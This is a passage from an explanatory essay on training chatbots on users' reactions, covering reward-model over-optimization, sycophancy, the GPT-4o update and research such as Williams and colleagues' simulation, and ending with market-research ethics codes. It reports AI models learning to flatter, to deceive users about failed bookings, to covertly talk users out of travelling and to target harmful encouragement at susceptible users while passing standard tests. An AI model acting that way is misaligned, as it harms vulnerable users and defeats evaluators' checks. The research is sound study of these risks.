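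Irvine and colleagues found that a reward model trained on 24 million examples made conversations about 50% longer, although some of that gain came from giving the model more of the conversation as input. The best version made them 70% longer. In a separate test with at least 10,000 new users in each group, the number of users who kept returning was more than 30% higher with the reward model.

The label is biased against replies that bring a conversation to a natural close. People stop talking for many reasons, some of which, such as a bus arriving, have nothing to do with the last reply. But these closing replies nearly always come near the end, so the reward model learns to give them lower scores, and a chatbot that solves someone's problem in two messages gets less credit than one that takes twenty.

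People who have longer conversations don't always return more often. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that people who had very long sessions with Microsoft's chatbot Zo came back less often, while the most frequent visitors had shorter sessions. This is only a correlation, and Chai's experiment raised both conversation length and return visits, but a company that trains on conversation length should still check return visits separately.

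Meta's character project combined most of these methods. It produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025 with the explicit aim of increasing engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. The researchers measured the breadth of engagement (the average share of periods in the test week when a user was active) and its depth (the amount of activity among users who were active at all). Of the eight versions released after the public launch, seven increased engagement. Version 14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

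Version 12 was the exception, and it is the clearest published example of training that optimizes too far for a reward model's score. The reward model for user traffic scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. A second reward model, for internal traffic, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a very high win rate as a warning and aim for about 60%, with a limit of 65%. They also watch for disagreement between the two reward models.

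Reward models also go out of date. One trained on preferences collected up to mid-November 2024 picked the annotators' choice in the next batch of interactive chats 54.6% of the time, barely better than chance. A version also trained on data from the new batch got 66.9%. The conversations or the annotators' tastes may have changed, or the old model may have learned details that didn't generalise. In any of these cases, a company that keeps training against last month's reward model will be using a poor predictor of what annotators now prefer.

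Meta decided not to use predicted thumbs-up ratings or continued conversations as direct rewards. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but often gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and thanks are common. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Ratings also varied by type of conversation, so the reward model could predict them well by recognising a romantic role-play instead of judging the reply. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier. Meta still used these signals to choose training examples, where it judged the risk to be lower.

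An unwanted behaviour can persist even after training stops rewarding it. In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

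Between the first and last versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The researchers describe the later replies as more uplifting and supportive, which may be true, but the project measured engagement, style, safety and instruction-following, not whether users were better off. The more positive tone could equally have come from encouragement that people needed or from praise they hadn't earned.

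### Training on the voice

Hume AI makes the most direct claim to train on emotional reactions. *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface* says that the company's 2024 voice assistant "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". Alan Cowen, then its chief executive, argued that ordinary ratings are superficial and full of errors, and that AI should learn from "proxies of human happiness" instead.

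Tone of voice is not necessarily a better guide to people's happiness than their ratings, though Cowen was right that ratings can be wrong. Somebody may sound delighted because the assistant flattered them, or frustrated because it told them something true. Hume AI itself writes in *About the Science* that expressions "aren't direct windows into the human mind". The launch announcement doesn't define the reward or report an A/B test, so it is evidence of what the company wanted to do but doesn't show that the method worked.

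Hume's later products rely more on people hired or recruited to rate voices. Tech Brew (2025) reports that Cowen founded Hume in 2021 to train models on emotional feedback, but that the company had since moved on to generating speech. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* says that Hume's VoiceEQ benchmark uses more than a million human ratings. Hume also now offers other developers a reward signal for training voice models. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* reports that Google DeepMind agreed in January 2026 to license Hume's technology and hire Cowen and several engineers. None of this shows that a large voice assistant is now trained on its users' tone of voice, although the technology to do so is for sale.

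### Predicting an audience's reactions

A reward model already simulates an audience, since its predictions replace people's reactions. Researchers are trying to replace brain scans with predictions too. Meta's TRIBE v2, the successor to *TRIBE* (2025), predicts fMRI responses across the brain from video, sound and language. It learned from more than 1,000 hours of scans of 720 people. d'Ascoli and colleagues report that it predicts responses to new material and in new people several times more accurately than older linear methods. It also reproduced a range of established results from experiments on vision and language.

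*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the original tests covered the brain's responses to faces, places, bodies and words, but left out three well-established patterns in how it responds to where an image falls in the field of view, the pitch of a sound, and motion.

An advertiser would also need to predict behaviour from brain activity. The pooled analysis by Scholz and colleagues suggests that real scans can be used to identify the more effective of two messages only about 54% of the time, so even a perfect simulation of a scan would be a weak predictor. The most useful signal in the crowdfunding and video studies came from the nucleus accumbens, which lies deep in the brain. According to the audit, TRIBE v2's predictions cover the cortical surface, which doesn't include that region.

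In a simulated focus group, a company asks a language model to answer as 40 different voters or customers, and gets results in minutes. But the answers aren't independent, because they all come from one model. If their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging all 40 removes no more error than averaging the answers of two independent people, because 40/(1 + 39 × 0.5) is about 2. Adding another thousand simulated voters would hardly help. To find out how accurate the panel is, the company would have to compare its answers with those of real people on new questions of the same kind.

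The RLinf team built software to record whether programmers accepted a code suggestion within ten seconds, but didn't have enough real users to train on. It instead trained a small model using an AI judge that scored code completions from 0 to 10. Training raised the model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model about 20 times its size that hadn't received this training. The small model learned to write completions that the judge preferred, but the experiment didn't include programmers, so it didn't measure whether they would accept more of them.

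## How training on reactions can lead to manipulation

A company can train a manipulative chatbot without meaning to. Training favours answers that got good reactions, and some answers get them by flattering people, frightening them or telling them something false. How far a model moves towards such answers depends on how strongly the training selects for good reactions and how high those answers can score.

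### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a chatbot, like Chai's, generates several replies and shows the user the one with the highest score. Suppose also that each score is the sum of the reply's benefit to the user and its exploitative appeal, meaning whatever attracts people by taking advantage of a weakness. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two replies averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages about 2.5. If benefit and exploitative appeal vary like effect and charm in the earlier advertising example, each supplies half of that improvement for any number of replies, so comparing more replies makes the chatbot both more manipulative and more helpful.

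The result is different if exploitative appeal has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. Most replies might have very little of it, while a rare one includes a claim that nobody else understands a lonely user. Suppose the share of replies with an exploitative appeal above *x* is 1/*x*², for any *x* of at least 1. Then a quarter of replies are above 2, and one in 100 is above 10. Benefit still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

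| Exploitative appeal | Replies compared | Average gain in benefit | Average gain in exploitative appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bell curve | 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Heavy tail | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Heavy tail | 100 | 0.3 | 16 |

With a heavy tail, the best of 100 replies scores far higher than the best of two but is slightly less useful to the user, even before counting any harm the exploitation does.

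The example assumes the heavy tail, which real answers may not have. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with 360 prompts that were likely to draw out disempowering answers, meaning ones that could distort a user's beliefs or take over their moral judgements and personal decisions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt. The researchers selected among them with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers did not raise the share of disempowering answers much, and it did not lower it.

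That score showed no sign of a heavy tail, but it didn't screen out the bad answers either. A reward model trained partly on honesty is also a better proxy than the length of a conversation, and choosing the best of 32 is mild selection compared with many rounds of training.

### A tactic that works on two users in a hundred

Some tactics please a few people and annoy everyone else. Suppose a tactic raises ratings by 1 point among 2% of users and lowers them by 0.1 among the other 98%. Training would discourage an AI from using it on everyone, because the average rating would change by 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.1, or −0.078. But training would encourage the AI to use it only on the 2%, because that would raise the average by 0.02.

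A broadcaster can't use the tactic on the 2% alone, because everybody gets the same programme. In a dial group of 40, about one person would turn the dial up and the rest would turn theirs down slightly, so a consultant who followed the average curve would cut the line. Averaging protects the minority in this case, although it can also hide that a minority is badly served. Chatbot users lose this protection because the chatbot writes a separate answer for each of them.

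On these figures, the tactic raises the average rating in any group where more than one person in 11 is susceptible, so the chatbot doesn't have to identify susceptible people accurately. Suppose a cue, such as a remark about being lonely, appears in the messages of 80% of susceptible users and 10% of the others. About 14% of the people who give the cue are susceptible, which is more than one in 11, so using the tactic on everyone who gives the cue raises the average rating across all users by 0.006. Nobody has to specify the cue, because training will strengthen any link between a cue and a well-rewarded answer.

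### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether training alone would produce such tactics. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each of four settings, the researchers repeatedly trained the model on its best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new conversations from the updated version.

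| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | Say the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
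| Politics | Asked a question that revealed their own opinion | Agree, even with extreme views |

The original model had almost always behaved well, apart from some of the advice conversations and a tendency to agree about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% did. The background information implied that those users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the background information gave different cues and never mentioned gullibility.

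Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. Models often scored about the same as before training, even when all the users they were trained on rewarded bad answers. When only 2% of users did, the scores showed no difference. Few prompts in a general test contain the cue that triggers the behaviour, so the test mainly measures how the model treats users who don't show that cue.

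Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought it had worked. The second was to have another model examine each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filtering model often missed such remarks, and real users would also find them harder to recognise as manipulation than a false claim about a booking.

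The experiment shows that if some users reward harmful answers and their messages reveal this, a model can learn to identify them. It can't show how many real people reward such answers, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. Some of the reactions were also implausible. In the advice setting, a user who went ahead with the harmful action had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which the researchers call unrealistic. They didn't try the experiment on real people because of the cost and the ethical problems. They repeated it with models of up to 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights), roughly three times the size of the first, and found similar behaviour.

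Their explanation also gives companies a reason to get ratings from paid annotators rather than users. A model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators who hold their own conversations with the model lose some of this protection, because they reveal things about themselves.

### Competing for an audience

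A model can also learn to mislead an audience as a whole. El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts in *Moloch's Bargain*. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two texts and a panel of 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the winning text, and in one version also on the panel's comments. Another language model then checked whether the texts contained false or misleading claims. The results below are for the version that used the comments.

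| Text and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

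El and Zou report the first row as a 188.6% increase in disinformation. That is correct, but it sounds larger than a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The increase is clearly too big to be chance, but most of the others, taken one at a time, could be. The rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches, for example, amounts to about four pitches. Still, five of the six rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's posts, which became both more popular and more accurate, so competing for an audience doesn't always make a model less honest.

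The simulated panel was a reasonable guide to what people like. In El and Zou's paired comparisons of sales pitches, human readers preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56%. But the comparisons tested only the pitches' appeal, not whether readers believed the false claims in them.

### Earlier evidence from social media

Social media companies had already selected posts by people's reactions on a much larger scale. In 2017, Facebook began to count an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes when it decided which posts to show. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and abuse, according to leaked company documents reported in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021). Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in 2020.

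An angry-face reaction is ambiguous because the reader may hate the post or share its anger. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, therefore asked Twitter users directly what they thought of the posts they saw. Twitter's algorithm showed them more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents than a timeline of the newest posts did. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but it may also have shown them more posts from their own side.

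These algorithms could only choose among posts that people had written. A language model trained on the same reactions can write new ones, so it isn't limited to tactics people have already tried.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a company training a chatbot on users' ratings and then having to withdraw the result is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

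Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose praising a bad plan loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 2 on users' ratings. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the ratings have 10%, praise scores −0.9 + 0.2, or −0.7. Now suppose that each of three changes moves another 10 percentage points of weight to the ratings. Any one of them raises the score to −0.4, and any two raise it to −0.1, but all three raise it to +0.2, so training starts to favour praise. A company that tested each change separately would miss this effect.

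The new model did well in OpenAI's general tests and in its A/B test with users. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but it did not require models to be tested for sycophancy before release. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy.

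The company therefore had to weigh a vague doubt from a few experts against good figures from users. It relied on the figures and released the model, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see problems with the model's behaviour. Late that night, to limit the damage, they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the old version, and the process took about 24 hours.

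The testers' unease was the only warning, because the A/B test measured much the same reactions as the training had rewarded. OpenAI has since changed its release process to give testers' doubts more weight.

OpenAI was also lucky that the new model flattered people in general, because staff could see the problem within days by using the model and reading feedback. If it had behaved badly with only 2% of users, as in the therapy simulation, staff might have used it for weeks without noticing.

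### What real users reward

Sharma and colleagues also looked for disempowering answers in real conversations, using a Claude model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The classifier found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. Claude rarely invented things outright. Most often, it agreed with what the user already believed, for example by confirming that ordinary technical glitches proved a conspiracy against them. The classifier found moderate or severe risks of any kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

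The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings were still above average if users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average if they had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude wrote for them and that they later regretted. Users can therefore mark down advice that they regret by the time they rate it, but they don't mark down a false belief that they still hold.

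This evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more challenging answer. The classification mostly measures risk, because the researchers couldn't see what users did afterwards or what they valued. Someone who asks for a ready-made message to an ex-partner may just be grateful to get one. Users also asked for much of this behavior, often pressing Claude for agreement or a verdict, so the high ratings may partly reflect that they got what they wanted.

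Experiments can separate the effect of a chatbot's answers from differences between the people asking. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three such experiments, with 2,405 people, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with somebody and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again.

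In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement influenced them just as much. Labeling an answer as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because readers often took neutral answers as agreement. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been right, so a participant who apologised after hearing only disapproval may have had nothing to apologise for. The other experiments avoided this problem by using invented conflicts in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, and they found larger effects.

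The researchers also compared 11 AI models with people, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum that they selected because readers had decided the writer had behaved badly. The models took the writer's side in 51% of the posts, and the human figure is 0% only because of that selection. A second group of readers would have disagreed with some of the verdicts, but the researchers report that their conclusion held when they used other people's judgements. Simanaitis Says (2026), a blog, quotes a critic named Meng, who objects that humans are likely to be sycophantic too and that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues reply that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. A friend's kindness may be a fair comparison for some of those roles, but not for an adviser people ask whether they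 are wrong.

Longer use may strengthen the preference for flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. At the end of the three weeks, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot were almost as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When participants could choose a style of chatbot, most chose the sycophantic one. They said it made them feel understood, not that it gave better advice.

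None of these researchers trained a chatbot on the reactions they recorded. Williams and colleagues did train chatbots on user reactions, but the users were simulated. The GPT-4o update came closest to a full test on real people, but the ratings were only one of several changes. There is fairly good evidence that users reward flattery and that training increases what users reward. How much more a particular product flatters as a result depends on what else is in its reward.

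### Open and covert persuasion

A chatbot that manipulated people would be more dangerous if it were also very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled humans in nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers.

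The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote about 300 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

Accuracy mattered much less. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. If people can't tell which claims are false, they can't penalise those claims in their ratings, so any company that trains on reactions has to check accuracy separately.

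These participants had agreed to discuss a particular question with somebody who was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

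The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. Covert persuasion had a detectable effect on a broader measure of opinion, but it was about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The covert campaign had few chances to work. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. These mentions were usually brief asides, and people who got more of them were no more persuaded. Users were also slightly more likely than the comparison group to call the assistant biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

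The researchers measured the 21-point effect immediately after the open conversation, so the gap between it and the 1-point effect may shrink with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point effect faded by the same proportion, about 3 points would be left. Either form of persuasion would then need repeating to have a lasting influence, and a chatbot that people use every day has more opportunities to repeat its persuasion than a campaign does.

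Velez and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a company could quietly change its users' politics by adding an instruction to its chatbot. But they didn't train the assistant on anyone's reactions, so it couldn't learn which arguments worked on which people. They also allowed it to mention the policy at most once in a relevant conversation. The average effect was 1 point, but the effect on a few susceptible users could have been much larger, although the researchers found no clear sign of such a group.

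Their assistant also argued with people, which is the opposite of what training on reactions usually encourages. The researchers checked this by using a reward model that predicts users' preferences to score replies to 437 messages. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. A company that trained on such scores would probably get a chatbot that argued less about politics.

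The greater risk from training on reactions is that a chatbot will agree with people about subjects they raise, such as a quarrel with a partner or a suspicion about a neighbour. It wouldn't face the shortage of openings that weakened the covert campaign, because the user starts the conversation. Users would also be less likely to complain of bias, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the chatbot that agreed with them as objective, fair or honest.

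## Which safeguards the testing industries adopted and which they did not

People who think a flattering chatbot is objective are unlikely to ask for protection from it, so somebody else has to provide it. Pollsters, market researchers and neuromarketing firms were writing rules for audience testing long before chatbots existed. Such rules can protect the people who take part in a test, the clients who pay for it, or the public that later hears the reworked message. Researchers need willing participants and paying clients, so both groups have some power to demand protection, but the public usually doesn't know that anyone tested the message. As one would expect, the rules on the whole protect participants and clients much better than the public, although clients have less protection than the codes suggest.

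### The people in the test

The most widely recognised rules are in ICC/ESOMAR (2025), an international code that the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association ESOMAR jointly maintain. More than 60 associations recognise it. Six of its 13 articles cover duties to the people whose data researchers collect, two cover duties to clients, one covers duties to the general public, and four concern the profession itself. The contents of the articles are as lopsided as this count, which is only a crude measure.

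Under the code, people can refuse to take part, leave at any time and have their data deleted where feasible. Researchers must tell them what the study is for and how long the data will be kept, and can't pass personal data to the client without consent. Taking part must not cause harm, including mental harm and excessive intrusion into private life. Children aged 12 or under need the consent of a parent or another responsible adult.

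The rules are looser when researchers observe people without asking them anything. Researchers should still get consent, but when they can't, they may rely on other legal grounds if they remove or obscure identifying details as soon as possible. A billboard camera like the one in the Mexico City lobby could probably meet that condition by deleting each face after classifying its expression, if local law allowed the recording.

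Researchers also have to keep research separate from selling, because someone who answers a "survey" and gets a sales pitch may refuse the next real survey. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), whose founders in 1947 included Paul Lazarsfeld of the Program Analyzer, was discussing the problem in 1964. HuffPost, drawing on the association's official history, reports that members strongly supported action against fake surveys that threatened interviewers' access to the public.

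The ban on disguised selling doesn't cover the main use of a dial test. ICC/ESOMAR define "non-research activity" as direct action toward a person whose data researchers collected, with the intent to change that person's attitudes or behaviour. Suppose a firm tests a script on 40 people and its client then broadcasts the script to four million. The firm would have to tell the 40 beforehand and get their separate consent if it wanted to win them over, but it doesn't need that consent to use their reactions to win over the four million. Live-reaction training doesn't fit this distinction, because the people who supply the reactions also use the next version of the product.

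Neuromarketing firms have a trade association, the NMSBA, with its own code. Members must explain their instruments in lay terms, and participants must say that they understand the procedure before they consent. Anyone under 18 needs a parent's consent. Firms that use brain imaging need a plan for incidental findings, such as a scan that happens to show a tumour. These protections are sensible, but the code's only penalty is loss of membership, and firms can sell brain scans without joining.

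The association says the code is meant to restore public confidence in neuromarketers, protect participants' privacy and protect buyers. But the code contains no duty to the people who see the finished advertisements. In the code, the association also asks critics of publicly known projects to bring their concerns to it before sharing them widely. This may prevent unfair attacks, but it also delays any warning to the public. An earlier version went further and barred members from publicly denigrating each other's work, a rule that the NMSBA (2013) removed.

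### The clients who buy the test

Both codes let clients check the work. ICC/ESOMAR require researchers to allow independent checks on how they collected and prepared the data, and the NMSBA requires members to let clients audit how they collect and process findings. But a client without training in neuroscience may not know what to look for.

In 2010, the Advertising Research Foundation, an American industry body, arranged an expert review of neuromarketing firms' work for its members. *Uncovering Emotion* (Stipp and Woodard, 2011) describes how eight firms tested television commercials supplied by large advertisers. The firms used EEG, fMRI, facial measurements and body sensors, and chose their own sample sizes. Twelve academic specialists reviewed the firms' reports, and four senior academics then questioned the firms in person.

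The reviewers found that neuromarketing studies usually had fewer than 100 participants, and sometimes only 20. Some firms replied that people's brains react more similarly than is often assumed, and that they took many measurements from each person. The reviewers accepted neither defence. Taking more measurements from one person doesn't show whether other people would react the same way. The reviewers also objected that few firms ran proper experiments, such as testing a commercial with and without a particular scene. Without that comparison, a firm can report that the readings rose during a scene but can't be sure that the scene caused the rise.

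Some firms combined several measurements into one score using a formula they had not explained or validated. Several firms also withheld information that the panel thought it needed to judge their methods, even though everyone involved had signed a nondisclosure agreement. If four professors working for the industry's own research foundation couldn't get an explanation, an ordinary client with a right to an audit may not learn much either.

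The foundation had hoped to learn which methods deserved trust. At a meeting with the firms, the sponsors discovered that many apparent contradictions arose because firms used one word, such as "attention", for different things. These differences in meaning didn't explain all the contradictions. Three of the four panel members later returned to the data with Duane Varan, who had helped the foundation recruit the reviewers. Varan, Lang and colleagues (2015), in *How reliable are neuromarketers' measures of advertising effectiveness*, concluded that the trial revealed "no common truth" among the firms. Varan sells audience measurements, so he had a commercial interest in the subject, though his co-authors were academics.

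When sellers' testing methods disagree, it is easy to look for a favorable result. If eight methods were independent and each approved half of all commercials, the chance that at least one would approve any given commercial would be 1 − (1/2)⁸, or 99.6%. Real methods are presumably not fully independent, but an agency that wanted to defend a weak commercial would still have a good chance of finding a method that approved it.

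Buyers of broadcast ratings have stronger protection. In the early 1960s, a US congressional committee held hearings on the accuracy of ratings and considered regulating them. According to the Media Rating Council's *History of MRC*, the committee preferred self-regulation with independent audits to government intervention. The industry set up the council, which writes minimum standards, has accounting firms audit the ratings services and accredits those that pass. Nielsen, the largest service, at first wanted audits without standards or accreditation, but Weekly Television Digest (1963) reported that it then applied for accreditation.

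Ratings companies still submit to audits voluntarily. A bill discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2005 would have compelled Nielsen to accept the auditors' changes if its ratings fell below minimum standards of accuracy, but Congress didn't pass it. The audit reports are also confidential, according to *MRC-accreditaties*, a page by the Belgian audience-measurement body CIM. Outsiders can look up which services are accredited but can't read the auditors' reasons.

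The council has acted against Nielsen, which now runs the Portable People Meters that Arbitron introduced. *Nielsen PPM Accreditation Revoked in Four Major Markets* (Coats, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the council revoked accreditation for the meter ratings in Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Jacksonville. It also denied accreditation in 18 other markets, according to *MRC Yanks PPM Accreditation From Four Markets* (Jacobson, 2026). Advertisers in those cities can now demand better evidence or lower prices, which is more than the reviewers of neuromarketing achieved. The council has been slower on AI. *MRC Moves to Set AI Standards for Audio Measurement* (Coats, 2026) reports that the council considers measurement companies already bound by its rules on AI oversight, but has no standards yet for the fastest-growing uses of AI in audio.

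These audits check whether the ratings are accurate, not what broadcasters do with them. Fox's minute-by-minute figures could have been perfectly accurate and still have changed what its producers covered. More accurate ratings would speed up that drift, because producers could learn sooner which subjects keep people watching.

### The public that hears the message

The main professional rule that protects the public requires pollsters to explain how they got the results they publish. Frank Luntz broke this rule. Before the 1994 congressional elections, he reported that at least 60 per cent of Americans favoured each element of the Republicans' Contract with America. AAPOR began investigating in January 1996, after a member complained, and asked him for basic facts such as the wording of his questions. AAPOR (1997) says he ignored its requests for about a year. He then gave partial information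 but refused to let the association publish any of it, because he considered the results proprietary. After a 14-month investigation, AAPOR found that he had violated its code of ethics.

Luntz's offence was non-disclosure, not the use of tested language. AAPOR's announcement didn't address whether the Contract's wording was manipulative, or even whether the 60 per cent figure was correct. However he had chosen his phrases, Luntz could have complied by publishing his questions and methods, or by keeping the results to himself, since the rule applied only to findings that researchers made public.

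AAPOR announced no penalty beyond the finding itself, which Salon (2000) called a formal reprimand. It couldn't expel Luntz because he wasn't a member. Three years after the finding, he was still working as a media pollster, with occasional jobs for MSNBC and U.S. News & World Report. His session for the Florida electricity company and his 170-page memo on language came later. He may have lost clients because of the reprimand, but he stayed in business.

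The rule covers only disclosure, as a later case shows. In 2009, AAPOR censured the polling firm Strategic Vision, another non-member, for failing to disclose its response rates and weighting. The chair of AAPOR's standards committee told Daily Research News Online that the investigation did not address the quality of the firm's work or the accuracy of its polls. HuffPost knew of only one pollster out of 21 that had published a response rate with its 2008 polls. The others avoided public censure by supplying the information later or explaining in good faith that they didn't have it, whereas AAPOR said that Strategic Vision had refused outright. A pollster is therefore more likely to be censured for withholding records than for admitting that it kept poor ones.

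AAPOR's members have since extended the disclosure rules to AI. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), as amended in June, requires researchers to disclose what they used AI for and how people checked its output. It bars them from counting AI-generated answers as coming from participants or describing them as a poll or survey. A company that published the opinions of 40 simulated voters would have to make clear that no real voters took part.

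Some of the general rules would also help viewers interpret a published dial test. Researchers who use volunteers must state that the sample wasn't random, and can't give a margin of error without explaining the model used to calculate it. A network that followed these rules would tell its viewers how it recruited the 25 people whose ratings produced the curve and what it asked them to rate.

But the amended code contains no rule about using findings to tune a message. It requires researchers to tell the public how they got published results and to issue corrections if they or their clients misrepresent those results. If a campaign tests 50 slogans and publishes only the winner, it has published no research findings, so neither duty applies. ICC/ESOMAR's article on the general public also covers only published findings, although it requires the client as well as the researcher to make sure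 those findings aren't misleading.

Both codes also require researchers to keep a client's results confidential unless the client agrees to release them. So a pollster who revealed that a candidate's seemingly spontaneous remark came from a dial session would probably be breaking the code.

### What the law adds

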